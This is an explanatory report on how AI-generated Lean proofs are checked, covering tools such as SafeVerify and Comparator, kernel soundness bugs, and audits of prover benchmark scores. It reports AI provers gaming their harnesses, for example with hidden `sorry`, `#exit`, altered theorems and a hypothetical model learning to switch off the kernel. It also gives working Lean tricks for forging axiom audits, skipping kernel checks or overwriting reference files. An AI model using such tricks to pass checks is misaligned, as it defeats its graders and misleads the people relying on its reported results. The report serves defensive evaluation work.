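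This search catches Rute's redefined plus sign only because of how the author wrote it, and it would also reject a harmless local notation. It can't detect an edited hypothesis because it doesn't have the original for comparison. LeanParanoia's documentation recommends confirming critical proofs with a checker that compares the submission with a trusted statement.

In the discussion of *FRO's new verifier*, Rute expected that people would often have to judge a proof for which nobody had written a reference file in advance. He first hoped that software could extract a short reference file from the finished proof, so that a person would need to read only the statement and its definitions. Böving thought it was risky to generate the reference automatically from an untrusted source. Rute then suggested writing the statement independently and using the submitted theorem to prove it. This is safer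 because a submission that proves something else won't be enough to prove the new statement.

### When the solver has to supply the answer

Matching is harder when the posed file leaves a definition blank. In the problem "find *x* such that *x*² = 4", the theorem refers to `answer`, which the posed file defines as `sorry`. A correct submission has to replace `sorry` with a value, which changes what the theorem means. A check that compares every definition would reject all solutions.

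Rute asked how a checker could tell that the theorem was "the same" after such a change. GasStationManager replied that the definition's type stays the same and that the theorem's meaning is supposed to depend on what the solver fills in. SafeVerify and `verify_proof` both follow this approach, requiring the blank definition to keep its name and type but letting the submission set its value. When `verify_proof` compares theorems up to definitional equality, it doesn't unfold these definitions. Otherwise `answer` would become `sorry` in one file and a number in the other, and the statements wouldn't match.

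SafeVerify's exception extends further than it may seem. It applies to any definition that depends on `sorry`, including a complete one that uses a blank one:

```lean
def f (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry       -- for the solver
def g (n : Nat) : Nat := f n + 1     -- supposed to stay fixed
theorem spec (n : Nat) : g n = n + 1 := sorry
```

The task is to find an *f* with *f*(*n*) + 1 = *n* + 1, where the target defines `g n` as `f n + 1`. A submission can redefine `g n` as `n + 1` and let `f` return 0 for every input. SafeVerify accepts this because `g` depends on `sorry` in the target, and SafeVerify doesn't compare the bodies of such definitions. Its documentation suggests having `g` take the function as an argument, so that `g` no longer depends on `sorry` and SafeVerify compares its body.

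Another approach, which Böving and Carneiro both suggested, is to ask for the answer and its proof as one object. The posed item has the type `{x : T // P x}`, so a solver has to provide an `x` together with a proof that `x` has property `P`. The type never changes, so ordinary type comparison is enough. Rute objected that the approach quickly becomes awkward, and Carneiro conceded that it doesn't handle universe levels well.

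`verify_proof` accepts a disproof of a "find *x*" problem only if it shows that no answer works. For a posed theorem `P answer`, the solver has to prove `∀ answer, ¬ P answer`. Otherwise, a solver could disprove the problem just by choosing a wrong *x* and refuting it.

None of these methods determines whether the answer is a proper one. Asked for the real solutions of `x ^ 2 = 4`, a solver could submit `{x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4}`, which only restates the question, instead of `{2, -2}`. Lean can prove that the two sets are equal, so any condition on the set that a Lean theorem could state holds for both or for neither. To tell them apart, a checker has to look at how the solver wrote the answer, and that requires a rule about notation.

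A rule that allows only numerals as answers works for a contest problem with a numerical answer. It is too narrow for a problem that asks for a function or an infinite family of numbers, and each operation added to the rule gives solvers another way to restate the question. Sun and colleagues' approved vocabulary is a reasonable convention, but someone still has to choose it. Axiom Math leaves the issue to its users, calling what counts as a closed-form solution "perhaps a philosophical question that cannot be answered in Lean".

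In the discussion of *FRO's new verifier*, Joseph Myers separated problems whose answers need a human check from those whose answers don't. If the answer has one standard form, such as a numeral, the reference file can state it, and the checker can compare the theorems as usual. If the answer has many legitimate forms, as in Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Myers expected a person to check that the answer doesn't just restate the problem.

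In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) call the usual practice of putting the answer in the statement "Easy Mode", because the prover doesn't have to find the answer as human contestants do.

### A reference theorem that the submission can cite

Posed files usually end with `sorry`, and this creates a problem if the submission runs in the same environment. Lean adds the unproved theorem to the environment, and later code can use it:

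```lean
theorem posed : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry    -- from the benchmark
theorem solution : 2 + 2 = 5 := posed    -- from the model
```

`solution` has the right type, and all the definitions match. As with a theorem left over from an earlier submission, Lean warns about `sorry` only for `posed`, but an axiom audit of `solution` lists `sorryAx`. SafeVerify avoids the shared environment by loading the two compiled files separately. Its axiom check would also catch a submission that included its own copy of `posed`.

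Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend writing benchmark problems with the keyword `proof_wanted`:

```lean
proof_wanted posed : 2 + 2 = 5
```

When the theorem `posed` is declared with `proof_wanted`, Lean checks that the statement makes sense but doesn't add it to the environment, so a later reference to `posed` causes an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues add that `proof_wanted` prevents the use of `native_decide`, because Lean never constructs a proof. This is true of the benchmark file, but the submission still has to contain a proof, and the harness has to check that proof's axioms.

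`proof_wanted` also doesn't suit every checker. SafeVerify goes through the declarations in the compiled target file, and a `proof_wanted` statement doesn't leave one there, so the tool would have no theorem to look for in the submission. This kind of comparison needs the target to be an ordinary theorem with `sorry`, in a separate file that the submission doesn't import.

Carneiro, who also disliked stating problems with `sorry`, preferred to make the statement a definition:

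```lean
def Target : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

`Target` is a proposition, not a proof, so a submission can't cite it as one. The submission builds on the trusted file, and the checker then uses the kernel to test whether the submitted theorem has the type `Target`. The check runs in a single environment, which avoids the difficulties of comparing two. Adding the contradictory variable fails because it gives the theorem the type `False → 2 + 2 = 5`, which differs from `Target`.

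Rute objected that AI models don't usually train on theorems whose statement is a single name. Carneiro replied that the submission could write the statement out in full, since the kernel can check that it is definitionally equal to `Target`. That answers the objection for problems that need only a proof, but when a problem also has a definition to fill in, Carneiro's design depends on combining the answer and the proof into one object, which has the drawbacks he had already conceded.

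### What recent provers used

Research teams describe very different checks. In the discussion of Rute's *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025), Thomas Zhu explained in January 2026 how his team had checked the results of Seed-Prover, ByteDance's prover. For benchmark results, the team first applied what Zhu called a "crude check", which required no errors, no `sorry` warnings and only the three standard axioms. The contradictory variable would pass this check. For the final submitted results, the team also checked that each theorem's type was definitionally equal to the original, which would catch the variable.

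Seed-Prover's type check produced a few false rejections. Zhu gave the example of a standard header containing `open Classical`, which can change how Lean elaborates a statement even though the theorem's text stays the same. The team inspected these cases by hand and concluded that they weren't hacks. The team hadn't used SafeVerify or Comparator, though Zhu said it might in the future.

*ProofEvolve* (2026) requires the kernel to accept each proof "at the stated type", allows only the standard axioms and rejects unfilled placeholders. It runs each candidate in a fresh process with a 300-second limit. *MerLean-Prover* checks the theorem's signature and its axioms, and the repaired reward for LongCat-Flash-Prover compares the structure of the whole file with the original. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* uses a second language model to check whether the statement is still the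 same. The model may accept harmless rewording more readily than a formal comparison would, but it can also make mistakes.

Teams that let agents work on open problems have used the dedicated tools. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes a system that writes new theorems as well as proofs, so no benchmark supplies the statements. After Lean accepts a proof, Comparator confirms which statements the proof establishes and which axioms it uses. The human authors then confirm that the Lean theorems express the claims in their paper.

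*OEIS Open* (2026) gave agents 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. The agents had shell access to their own Lean installation and could have edited the statement file, so the evaluators ran SafeVerify against a separate copy. They then re-checked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, which confirmed every solution SafeVerify had accepted, except those for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources.

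## What else can a submitted file do to its own check, and what stops it?

Comparing a submission with the posed file works only if the submission can't change the posed file or the comparison. Lean doesn't guarantee this by itself, because a Lean file is also a program, and Lean runs parts of it during compilation. This line, for example, creates a file on disk as soon as Lean compiles it:

```lean
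#eval IO.FS.writeFile "note.txt" "Lean wrote this while compiling"
```

Ordinary mathematics depends on this ability. Tactics such as `norm_num` are Lean programs, and anyone can write new tactics, notation and commands in the same file as a theorem. But according to The Lean Language Reference, someone who builds a malicious library without protection may lose control of the computer, and later checks on that computer would be meaningless.

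### From hidden text to altered files

The simplest tricks keep Lean from reading the posed theorem. Suppose a harness gives the model one slot for lemmas above the theorem and another for the proof below it. The model can open a comment at the end of the first slot and close it at the start of the second:

```lean
/-                                  -- end of the model's lemmas
theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := by    -- supplied by the harness
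-/                                  -- start of the model's proof
```

The posed statement is in the file word for word, but Lean skips it and reports no errors.

The command `#exit` does the same to everything below it, and the LongCat team found it in accepted proofs from its own model. If the harness appends `#print axioms target` to the submission, `#exit` disables that audit too.

A submission can also change what the word `theorem` does. Lean lets users attach new code to existing commands, so a file could make `theorem` do nothing, a case Morrison compares with the `apply?` bug. Looking up the theorem by name would expose this. A subtler version could record the trivial statement `True` under the expected name, so the checker also has to compare statements.

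Other tricks get a declaration into the environment without the kernel's approval. Limperg did this with `falso`, using a few lines of code. An option meant for debugging also turns off the kernel check:

```lean
set_option debug.skipKernelTC true
```

This line lets in a faulty proof term that the kernel would have rejected, though it doesn't prove anything by itself. The Lean Language Reference gives the option as an example of code that clearly serves only to get around the system. In the discussion of *FRO's new verifier*, Rute imagined a model whose proofs pass the tactics but fail in the kernel, and which learns during training to switch the kernel off. Replaying the declarations through the kernel in a separate run defeats both tricks.

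A submission can tamper with messages too. Lean has a command for testing error messages, `#guard_msgs`, that can also discard them:

```lean
#guard_msgs (drop warning) in
theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
```

The first line removes the usual warning about `sorry`, so a harness that reads only messages counts the theorem as proved. An axiom audit still lists `sorryAx`, but the submission can forge the audit's output if the harness runs the audit at the end of the same file:

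```lean
#eval IO.println "'target' depends on axioms: [propext]"
#exit
```

A harness avoids this by auditing the compiled theorem in a separate process.

A submission can do the most damage if it can write to the disk. It could overwrite the reference file, replacing 2 + 2 = 5 with 2 + 2 = 4, and even a flawless comparison would then report a match. It could also alter the compiled copy of Mathlib that later checks use, or the file where the harness stores its verdicts. Only restrictions from outside Lean, such as those of the operating system, can prevent this.

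In the table, "possible" marks tricks that follow from how Lean works, not from a reported case.

| Trick | Evidence | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment around the posed theorem | Possible | Looking up the theorem by name |
| `#exit` | Found in a model's output (LongCat) | Looking up the theorem by name |
| New meaning for `theorem` | Possible | Comparing the recorded statement |
| Declaration that skips the kernel | Shown by a person (Limperg) | Replaying declarations through the kernel |
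| Hidden or forged messages | Possible | Auditing the compiled theorem separately |
| Altered reference file | Possible | Limiting what the submission can write |

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) started a discussion in which Vlad Tsyrklevich asked why anyone besides AI companies should care about gamed proofs. He worried more about his own computer, because reading a proof properly means opening it in an editor, which runs its code. An attacker could target Mathlib reviewers this way. Henrik Böving replied that a checker nobody can trick is also useful to the public, since it settles false claims without an expert having to answer each one. A harness for AI provers risks both accepting gamed proofs and running malicious code, because it runs thousands of files that nobody has read.

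### How Comparator works

In May 2025, Rute (2025) listed requirements for a better checker. It should have no known exploits through tactics, macros or other user code, and it could make a few false rejections but no false acceptances. Comparator has similar aims. Böving wrote it for the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean. According to the *Comparator* documentation, the FRO originally developed the tool to support AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions on Kaggle.

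Comparator takes two files. `Challenge.lean` contains the posed theorem, usually with `sorry` as its proof, and `Solution.lean` contains the submission. Böving's design trusts the first file completely and assumes that the second may be "arbitrarily evil". A settings file names the theorems to check and the axioms to allow:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
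  "theorem_names": ["mathd_algebra_10"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The check then has six steps:

1. Comparator builds the Challenge file in a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions on what a program can do. The build can read the whole disk, but it can write only to the project's build folder, `.lake`, and to `/dev`, where Linux keeps its device files. It has no network access.
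2. A separate program, lean4export, converts the compiled Challenge into text. It also runs in a sandbox, without write access to the build folder.
3. Comparator repeats both steps for the Solution file.
4. It checks that every declaration used in the posed statement is the same in both exports. It always includes the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially.
5. It checks that the submitted proofs use only the permitted axioms.
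6. It sends the Solution's declarations through Lean's kernel and, if the user sets `enable_nanoda`, also through nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

In October 2025, Böving counted only 176 lines of code for the comparison, the axiom check and the kernel check together, and said the protective steps before them took most of the time.

The conversion to text protects Comparator from the compiled file. Lean normally maps an `.olean` file into memory and follows the memory addresses inside it without validating them. A specially crafted file could exploit this to take over the program that loads it and make that program print a false verdict. With Comparator, the file could at worst take over lean4export, which can only send text to the checker.

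Comparator exports the Challenge before the Solution compiles. This order also matters, because the Solution, while compiling, can write to the folder that holds the compiled Challenge.

This design also deals with the tricks in the table. A theorem that Lean skipped is missing from the export, so Comparator can't find it under the name in the settings file. An unchecked declaration still has to pass the kernel in step 6. Hiding warnings doesn't help, because Comparator checks the proof itself for `sorryAx`.

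### The axioms a user permits

Comparator trusts any axiom on the permitted list, so a careless list can undo the rest of the check. The usual temptation is `native_decide`, which speeds up long calculations by running compiled code and then adding the result as an axiom. A submission can make the compiled code disagree with the definition, as in this variation on an example from Hanson:

```lean
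@[implemented_by false]
def b : Bool := true
theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  have h : b = false := by native_decide
  exact absurd h (by decide)
```

The first line makes the compiler use `false` wherever the program uses `b`. `native_decide` therefore gives a proof that `b` is false, while the kernel uses the definition, which makes `b` true. This contradiction proves the theorem. Böving warned that `native_decide` remains "as exploitable as ever" for anyone who permits its axioms.

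Banning `implemented_by` in submissions isn't enough, because Lean's own library can also contain functions whose compiled code disagrees with their definitions. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) described such a fault in a function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely high position, the function returns an empty string according to its definition, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits, a security company, used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean 4.33.1, and the editor displayed the double blue check marks that normally indicate a proved theorem.

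The trick was visible in the output of `#print axioms`, which listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` next to the three standard axioms. Since version 4.29.0, Lean adds a separate axiom for each native computation. A Comparator user who permits only the three standard axioms would reject the proof.

In October 2025, Comparator couldn't handle problems that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. It now accepts them if the user lists the blank definitions under `definition_names`. The solver's answer might merely restate the question, so Lean's documentation requires an additional check of every such answer, possibly by a human.

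### What Comparator takes for granted

Comparator's documentation lists several conditions that must hold for a pass to be reliable. The user has to trust everything the Challenge file imports. Suppose the Challenge file and the submitted file both import a third file that the model can edit, and the model changes that file's definition of `Even n` to `True`. The posed theorem `Even 7` is then trivial to prove, and Comparator finds no difference between the two files because both use the false definition. The user also has to control the project's build configuration.

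Second, nobody should have already compiled the submission, or any other potentially hostile file, in the same place. An ordinary build has no sandbox, so the submission could have rewritten `Challenge.lean`. Comparator would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Boris Alexeev, who works on Erdős problems with AI, said in the discussion of Rute's *Does anyone use Comparator?* that this condition didn't fit how he worked, because he often edits and compiles parts of a solution for a long time before it is finished. Rute answered that he could compile as much as he liked if the Challenge file was safe elsewhere, such as in an online repository, and someone ran the final check on a fresh machine. Rute also thought that current AI wasn't capable of the hacking this condition guards against, and that Comparator would still be the best available checker for someone who ignored the condition.

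Chris Henson suggested deleting the `.lake` folder, which holds compiled files, or using a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy is safer because deleting `.lake` doesn't restore a changed `Challenge.lean`. An automated harness should use a fresh copy for every submission, since even a sandboxed build can write to `.lake` and might leave something behind for the next check.

The remaining conditions concern the sandbox and the kernel. Comparator's original sandbox, landrun, has to work correctly, and the user shouldn't run Comparator from a privileged account. A submission that escaped the sandbox could alter the reference file or Comparator itself. The documented command includes an extra restriction that guards against a known landrun weakness that Linux 7.1 is due to fix. Users can avoid relying on landrun for the Solution by supplying files they have safely compiled elsewhere. Lean's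 kernel also has to be correct or, if the user runs nanoda as well, at least one of the two kernels has to be.

### Would Comparator have caught the `apply?` proofs?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call Comparator an important step toward trustworthy evaluation. Its design suggests that it addresses the `apply?` bug, although they give that bug as an example of a problem it doesn't address, because the bug "operated below the tactic layer".

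On Lean 4.9.0, the false theorem never entered the environment, so it would also have been missing from the compiled file and the export. Unlike lean4checker, Comparator starts with a list of theorems to look for. When Rute asked about exploits that crash Lean "in just the right way" to keep a theorem out of the environment, Böving replied that Comparator doesn't accept a theorem that is missing from the `.olean` file. On Lean 4.13.0 and later, the environment does contain the theorem, and the axiom check would find `sorryAx`.

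This conclusion comes from Comparator's design, not from an experiment. The closest test used Lewis's autograder, which also looked for the theorem by name and rejected Zhu's example on Lean 4.9.0. DeepSeek could not have used Comparator, which didn't exist when DeepSeek released its model. Comparator also doesn't restore Lean's missing warning, so on an old version of Lean, a training harness that reads only messages has the same problem even if someone runs Comparator on the final results.

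### Comparator in practice

In December 2025, Rute asked whether anyone used Comparator, assuming that nobody did. Alexeev checked his proofs by hand or with a script he called "definitely easily exploitable". Rute tried Comparator himself and found landrun a burden, because nothing else in the Lean ecosystem requires Linux or the programming language Go.

James Hanson's first attempts at the setup failed because the project's configuration didn't list the two files as build targets. He then got an "incompatible header" error, and Böving explained that lean4export had to use the same version of Lean as the project. Hanson matched all the versions at a release candidate of 4.27.0, but the error persisted until he went back to a release candidate of 4.26.0.

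Zhu suggested publishing a tagged release of Comparator for every version of Lean, and Morrison arranged this in January 2026. Reservoir, Lean's package registry, now lists 33 versions of Comparator, up to the one for Lean 4.35.0 from October 2026.

The check takes much longer than an ordinary REPL run. Böving reported that checking a proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on one processor core, with Mathlib already compiled. He considered this acceptable for a final verdict but too slow for training.

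Axiom Math's *comparator* runs Comparator as an online service. It always uses Lean 4.21.0, even if the user requests another version, so it may reject correct proofs written for other versions. It reports success if Comparator's output contains the phrase "Your solution is okay!" That output includes messages from the build, so a submission might be able to print the phrase itself. It is safer to also check the exit status, which the service reports separately.

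Much larger proofs can also be checked. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean FRO declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* adds that Comparator confirmed the statement and that all the kernels accepted the proof. nanoda took 28 minutes with 80 threads, or up to 37 hours of processor time.

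Lean's developers also run lean-eval, a public benchmark of hard formalization problems graded only by Comparator. Readable or reusable code earns no extra credit, according to the leaderboard page. Solvers write their proofs in `Submission.lean` and can add other files. A short, fixed `Solution.lean` connects their theorem to the one in `Challenge.lean`.

lean-eval has removed several of the obstacles that early users met. According to Lean's instructions for the benchmark, Comparator and its exporter now come with Lean itself, so their versions always match. Lean's kernel and nanoda are both mandatory. A different sandbox, bubblewrap, replaces landrun, though it still needs Linux. When the benchmark's own scoring script runs, submissions can read the shared compiled libraries but can't change them. The benchmark supports two versions of Lean, 4.35.0 and a release candidate of 4.36.0. Its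 automatic tests confirm that every problem compiles on both, but not that the statement has exactly the same meaning in each.

### When the kernel is wrong

No harness can fully protect against a fault in the kernel, as two cases from 2026 illustrate. In January Hanson posted a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that used low-level code to give the kernel a malformed number. It passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, but Comparator rejected it because converting the file to text turned the malformed number into an ordinary one. SafeVerify's developer blocked the trick within hours. In July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug also affected Comparator. According to the developers' account quoted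 in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. The developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report on 28 July, and Brossard sent a public security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), on 2 August.

A second kernel still makes an attack harder, since a false proof has to pass both, but how much harder depends on how independent the kernels are. Lean4Lean shared the July bug because the relevant part of its design was copied from Lean's kernel. Separately written kernels can also have the same bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes two further kernel faults that the developers fixed in August. nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent had written for one of them, but it accepted a false proof based on the other.

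## How often do these failures occur, and how much do they change reported scores?

Kernel exploits are rare, and Lean's developers tend to fix them quickly. Audits of provers' results have mostly found a simpler fault, a leftover `sorry` that the harness missed. How often it occurs depends heavily on the model and the benchmark. In one audit, a prover lost up to 44% of the PutnamBench problems it had apparently solved, while two other provers lost none.

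### An axiom audit of three open provers

Vamshi and Yang carried out that audit while testing a new search method. They ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover on miniF2F, PutnamBench and two physics benchmarks. In plain sampling, a model wrote a fixed number of independent proofs per problem. In tree search, it had the same number of attempts but first suggested proof steps in plain English, and the search gave more attempts to the steps that scored well.

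They added `#print axioms` to every proof that compiled, compiled it again and discarded it if the list contained `sorryAx`. If the proof also contained `apply?` or the cardinal functions known from the DeepSeek case, they deleted that part and confirmed that the proof stopped compiling. Only DeepSeek's model had proofs discarded, and only on PutnamBench:

| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed | Share removed |
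|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| Plain sampling, 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 | 43% |

The score of 44 was 76% higher than the audited score of 25, although the 19-problem difference is only 2.9% of the 659 problems in the benchmark. The audit also reversed a ranking. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model seemed to beat Goedel-Prover by 44 problems to 36, but after the audit it trailed by 25 to 36. In plain sampling, the audit reduced the apparent gain from going from 32 to 128 attempts from five solved problems to one.

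These numbers come from a single run per setting, and some of the counts are very small. For 4 out of 13, a standard 95% confidence interval is 9% to 61%.

An ordinary software upgrade can change a score by a similar amount. Vamshi and Yang cite an experiment in which the larger Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 86 PutnamBench problems with an older version of Mathlib and 75 with a newer one. Its miniF2F score fell from 90% to 80%.

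On the physics benchmark PhysLeandata, DeepSeek's model produced the suspicious patterns for 1 of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model lacks the knowledge of formal physics needed to write the surrounding code, which has to compile for the exploit to work. That is plausible for physics, but it doesn't explain why the exploit also failed to raise the model's score on the miniF2F test set, where the model solves at least three quarters of the problems.

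Under its stated rule, the audit would still have counted a proof that relied on an invented axiom or on `native_decide`. It also couldn't detect a changed theorem, and the model could have changed one because the prompt allowed it to begin its answer with the theorem declaration.

### Did tree search amplify the exploit?

Tree search produced more false passes than plain sampling at both budgets. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute this to the search, although they say it could increase the number of false passes from a model that already produces them.

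Their caution is justified. With 128 attempts, tree search found 2.5 times as many genuine solutions and 2.4 times as many false ones, so the false share hardly changed. With 32 attempts, false solutions rose proportionally more (from 4 to 11) than genuine ones (from 9 to 16), but these counts are too small to establish a trend.

The search can amplify an exploit because its scores depend on the harness. Each suggested step's score is a critic's rating between 0 and 1 plus the fraction of its proof attempts that the harness accepted. Suppose step A has a rating of 0.8 and no accepted proofs, while step B has a rating of 0.5 and one false pass in two attempts. A then scores 0.8 and B scores 1.0. The search also gives a bonus to steps it has rarely tried, but after the first round it has tried each step once, so the bonuses are equal. It therefore makes its next attempts from B because of the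 false pass.

However, a benchmark counts each problem only once, and this problem already counts as solved, so more false proofs of it can't raise the unaudited score. The misdirected attempts can only make the model less likely to also find a genuine proof, which would have kept the problem in the count after the audit.

The extra problems with false passes must therefore have another source, likely the English steps. The prompt tells the model to turn each step into an intermediate fact with `have`. This may help it write a file in which everything compiles except one hard fact, which DeepSeek's model can then appear to prove with `apply?`. The search also raised Goedel-Prover's total from 22 to 36 solved problems with 128 attempts, but Goedel-Prover did not tend to use `apply?` this way, and all 36 survived the audit. A second run in which the search scored only audited proofs would show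 how many genuine solutions the first run missed because of the false passes.

### Why the harness missed the `sorry`

It is odd that the false proofs passed, because Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, and the bug that hid the warning from DeepSeek affected ordinary theorems only up to version 4.12.0. Their harness also used the Kimina Lean Server, which in May 2025 had correctly marked DeepSeek's matrix proof as valid only if `sorry` was allowed.

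Vamshi and Yang conclude that the old bug persists in Lean 4.15.0, but their example suggests a different explanation. For `putnam_1997_b5`, `#print axioms` listed four axioms, including `sorryAx`. Under the old bug, the theorem would have been missing from the environment and the command would have returned an error. Lean had therefore recorded the theorem, and in version 4.15.0 it should also have warned about the `sorry`.

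The proof also lacks half of the old exploit. The model tries several tactics on the induction step and ends with this:

```lean
(try { apply? }) <;> omega
```

There are no cardinals and no `Type*` to create a stray universe level. `apply?` gives the usual warning when there is no stray level, even on Lean 4.9.0.

Most likely, Lean issued the warning and the harness ignored it. Vamshi and Yang describe their check in some places as a scan of the source text for the word `sorry`, which would miss a placeholder that `apply?` inserted, and in other places as the server's own detection. If the check relied on the server, their code may have read the wrong field of the reply, or version 2.0.0 of the server may have reported `sorry` differently from the version that caught the matrix proof. The server's full reply to `putnam_1997_b5` would settle the question.

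If this explanation is right, the audit measured how much a weak test for `sorry` overcounts. A harness that rejected any proof triggering Lean's warning would have discarded the same proofs without `#print axioms`. The shares in the table don't carry over to DeepSeek's published scores. DeepSeek's harness missed `apply?` only in proofs with a stray universe level, whereas the harness in the audit apparently missed it in ordinary proofs too.

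### Proofs that laboratories published

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) checked the axioms of 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from the 72B version of Kimina-Prover. None depended on `sorry`, but 11 of the Kimina proofs used `native_decide`. That doesn't make the 11 theorems false, but banning the tactic would lower Kimina-Prover's score on the 244 test problems from 80.7% to 76.2%.

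DeepSeek's perfect result probably reflects an earlier cleanup. The company first published 439 proofs, and removing the false `apply?` proof leaves 438, the number that Yang and colleagues audited. One false proof in the original 439 is an error rate of 0.2%, and it raised the validation score from 90.6% to 91.0%.

A published collection also contains only one proof per solved problem. If a model makes 8,192 attempts and has both false passes and a valid proof among them, the laboratory can publish the valid one. Readers can use such a collection to confirm a score, but not to measure how often the harness was wrong across all the attempts.

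ProofGate could not audit the third system it considered, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the files released as its miniF2F proofs were the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Vamshi and Yang partly filled this gap. They generated new proofs with the 8B version and found none that used `sorry`.

Neither the axiom check in ProofGate nor the one by Vamshi and Yang compares the theorem with the posed statement. ProofGate also reports that 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items are misaligned, meaning that the Lean statement doesn't match the English problem. This figure estimates how well the benchmark was translated, not whether a model changed the theorem. It is based on a language model's measure of text similarity, which might barely change when `≤` is replaced with `<`.

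The volunteers who re-checked the miniF2F proofs of Ren and colleagues had a similar problem, because SafeVerify needs a reference file and miniF2F exists in several versions. Thomas Zhu suggested making one from DeepSeek's own files by replacing the proofs with `sorry`. GasStationManager replied that this was not the safest practice in general but should be fine if DeepSeek's model had written only the text after the statement. A reference file made this way matches the submission even if the model altered the theorem. The re-check is therefore good evidence about the use of `sorry` and axioms, but not about whether the model changed the theorem statements.

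### How PutnamBench checks its leaderboard

George Tsoukalas of PutnamBench asked DeepSeek for its proofs on release day so that he could validate them before adding the model to the leaderboard. Joseph Myers asked on the forum whether validation included checking that the proofs solved the intended problems and not just faulty formal versions. Tsoukalas did check this, by reading the proofs alongside the English problems as well as running SafeVerify. He found no exploits among the 49 proofs in the 671B model's headline result, whereas false passes make up much of the 7B model's score in Vamshi and Yang's audit.

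He reported his results about a month after asking for the proofs. Reading every proof is much harder for recent submissions. The Lean version of the benchmark now has 672 problems, according to the project page by Tsoukalas and colleagues, and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system solved all of them. The company submitted the results for verification on 25 August 2026, and they appeared the same day.

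Comparator could check 672 proofs in less than four hours on one processor core if each took 20 seconds, the time Henrik Böving reported for one Erdős proof. But a person could hardly read them all, since Aleph's proofs contain about 18 lemmas on average.

Human review matters here because Aleph changed some of the theorems. Logical Intelligence says the system had access to the English problems and corrected errors in 28 of the formal statements. An earlier edition of Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports 15 corrections in a run the company submitted on 15 December, which appeared a week later.

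Two of DeepSeek's 49 problems had faulty statements that needed correcting. Software that compares statements can't tell a correction from a substitution, because in both cases the theorem proved differs from the one posed, so someone has to compare each new version with the English problem. If PutnamBench rejected all 28 changed statements, Aleph's score would fall from 100% to 95.8%. That is the largest possible effect of the changes, not an estimate of how many were wrong.

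### What Lean users had seen

In December 2025, Rute wrote that AI systems exploiting quirks of Lean had been "rare so far". Two months later, in the discussion of Hatfield's benchmark, Adomas Baliuka hadn't heard of any cases on benchmarks. The LongCat team's paper appeared the following month and reported hundreds of suspicious proofs from a single training run.

These accounts are compatible because forum users mostly see finished proofs that someone chose to share. Rute was writing about amateurs and mathematicians who use AI to formalize their results, whereas LongCat's model had received rewards for false passes. Rute also mentioned the DeepSeek case as a partial exception.

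Tests of models that weren't being trained against the checker support the users' impression. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* covered 303 logic problems and found no systematic gaming when models wrote statements and proofs together. Between 87% and 99% of the Lean files compiled. SafeVerify rejected 10.5% of the coding agents' proofs in Patel's collection, but mostly because they used `native_decide`.

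Honest mistakes also produced false claims. Hatfield tested Gemini 3 Flash on 297 conjectures labeled as unsolved and announced one verified solution, to Green's Problem 24. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the theorem was only an easy upper bound already in the literature, and that the benchmark had wrongly labeled it as open. Hatfield agreed to withdraw the claim.

In Rute's discussion, Boris Alexeev called incorrect formal statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. He also admitted posting proofs that used `native_decide` without realizing it. Harmonic's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used the tactic too, and Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded they were fine.

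Errors in formal statements can also lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 problems with proven faults, all impossible to prove as written. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Exploits can raise a benchmark score while faulty problems lower it, and neither effect is visible from the total.

### Altered statements, closed models and training rewards

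The audits provide good evidence about `sorry` in a few open models but much less about altered statements. The LongCat team looked for altered statements and found only 4, but its reward had always rejected them, so the count doesn't show how often a model would edit the theorem if the harness allowed it.

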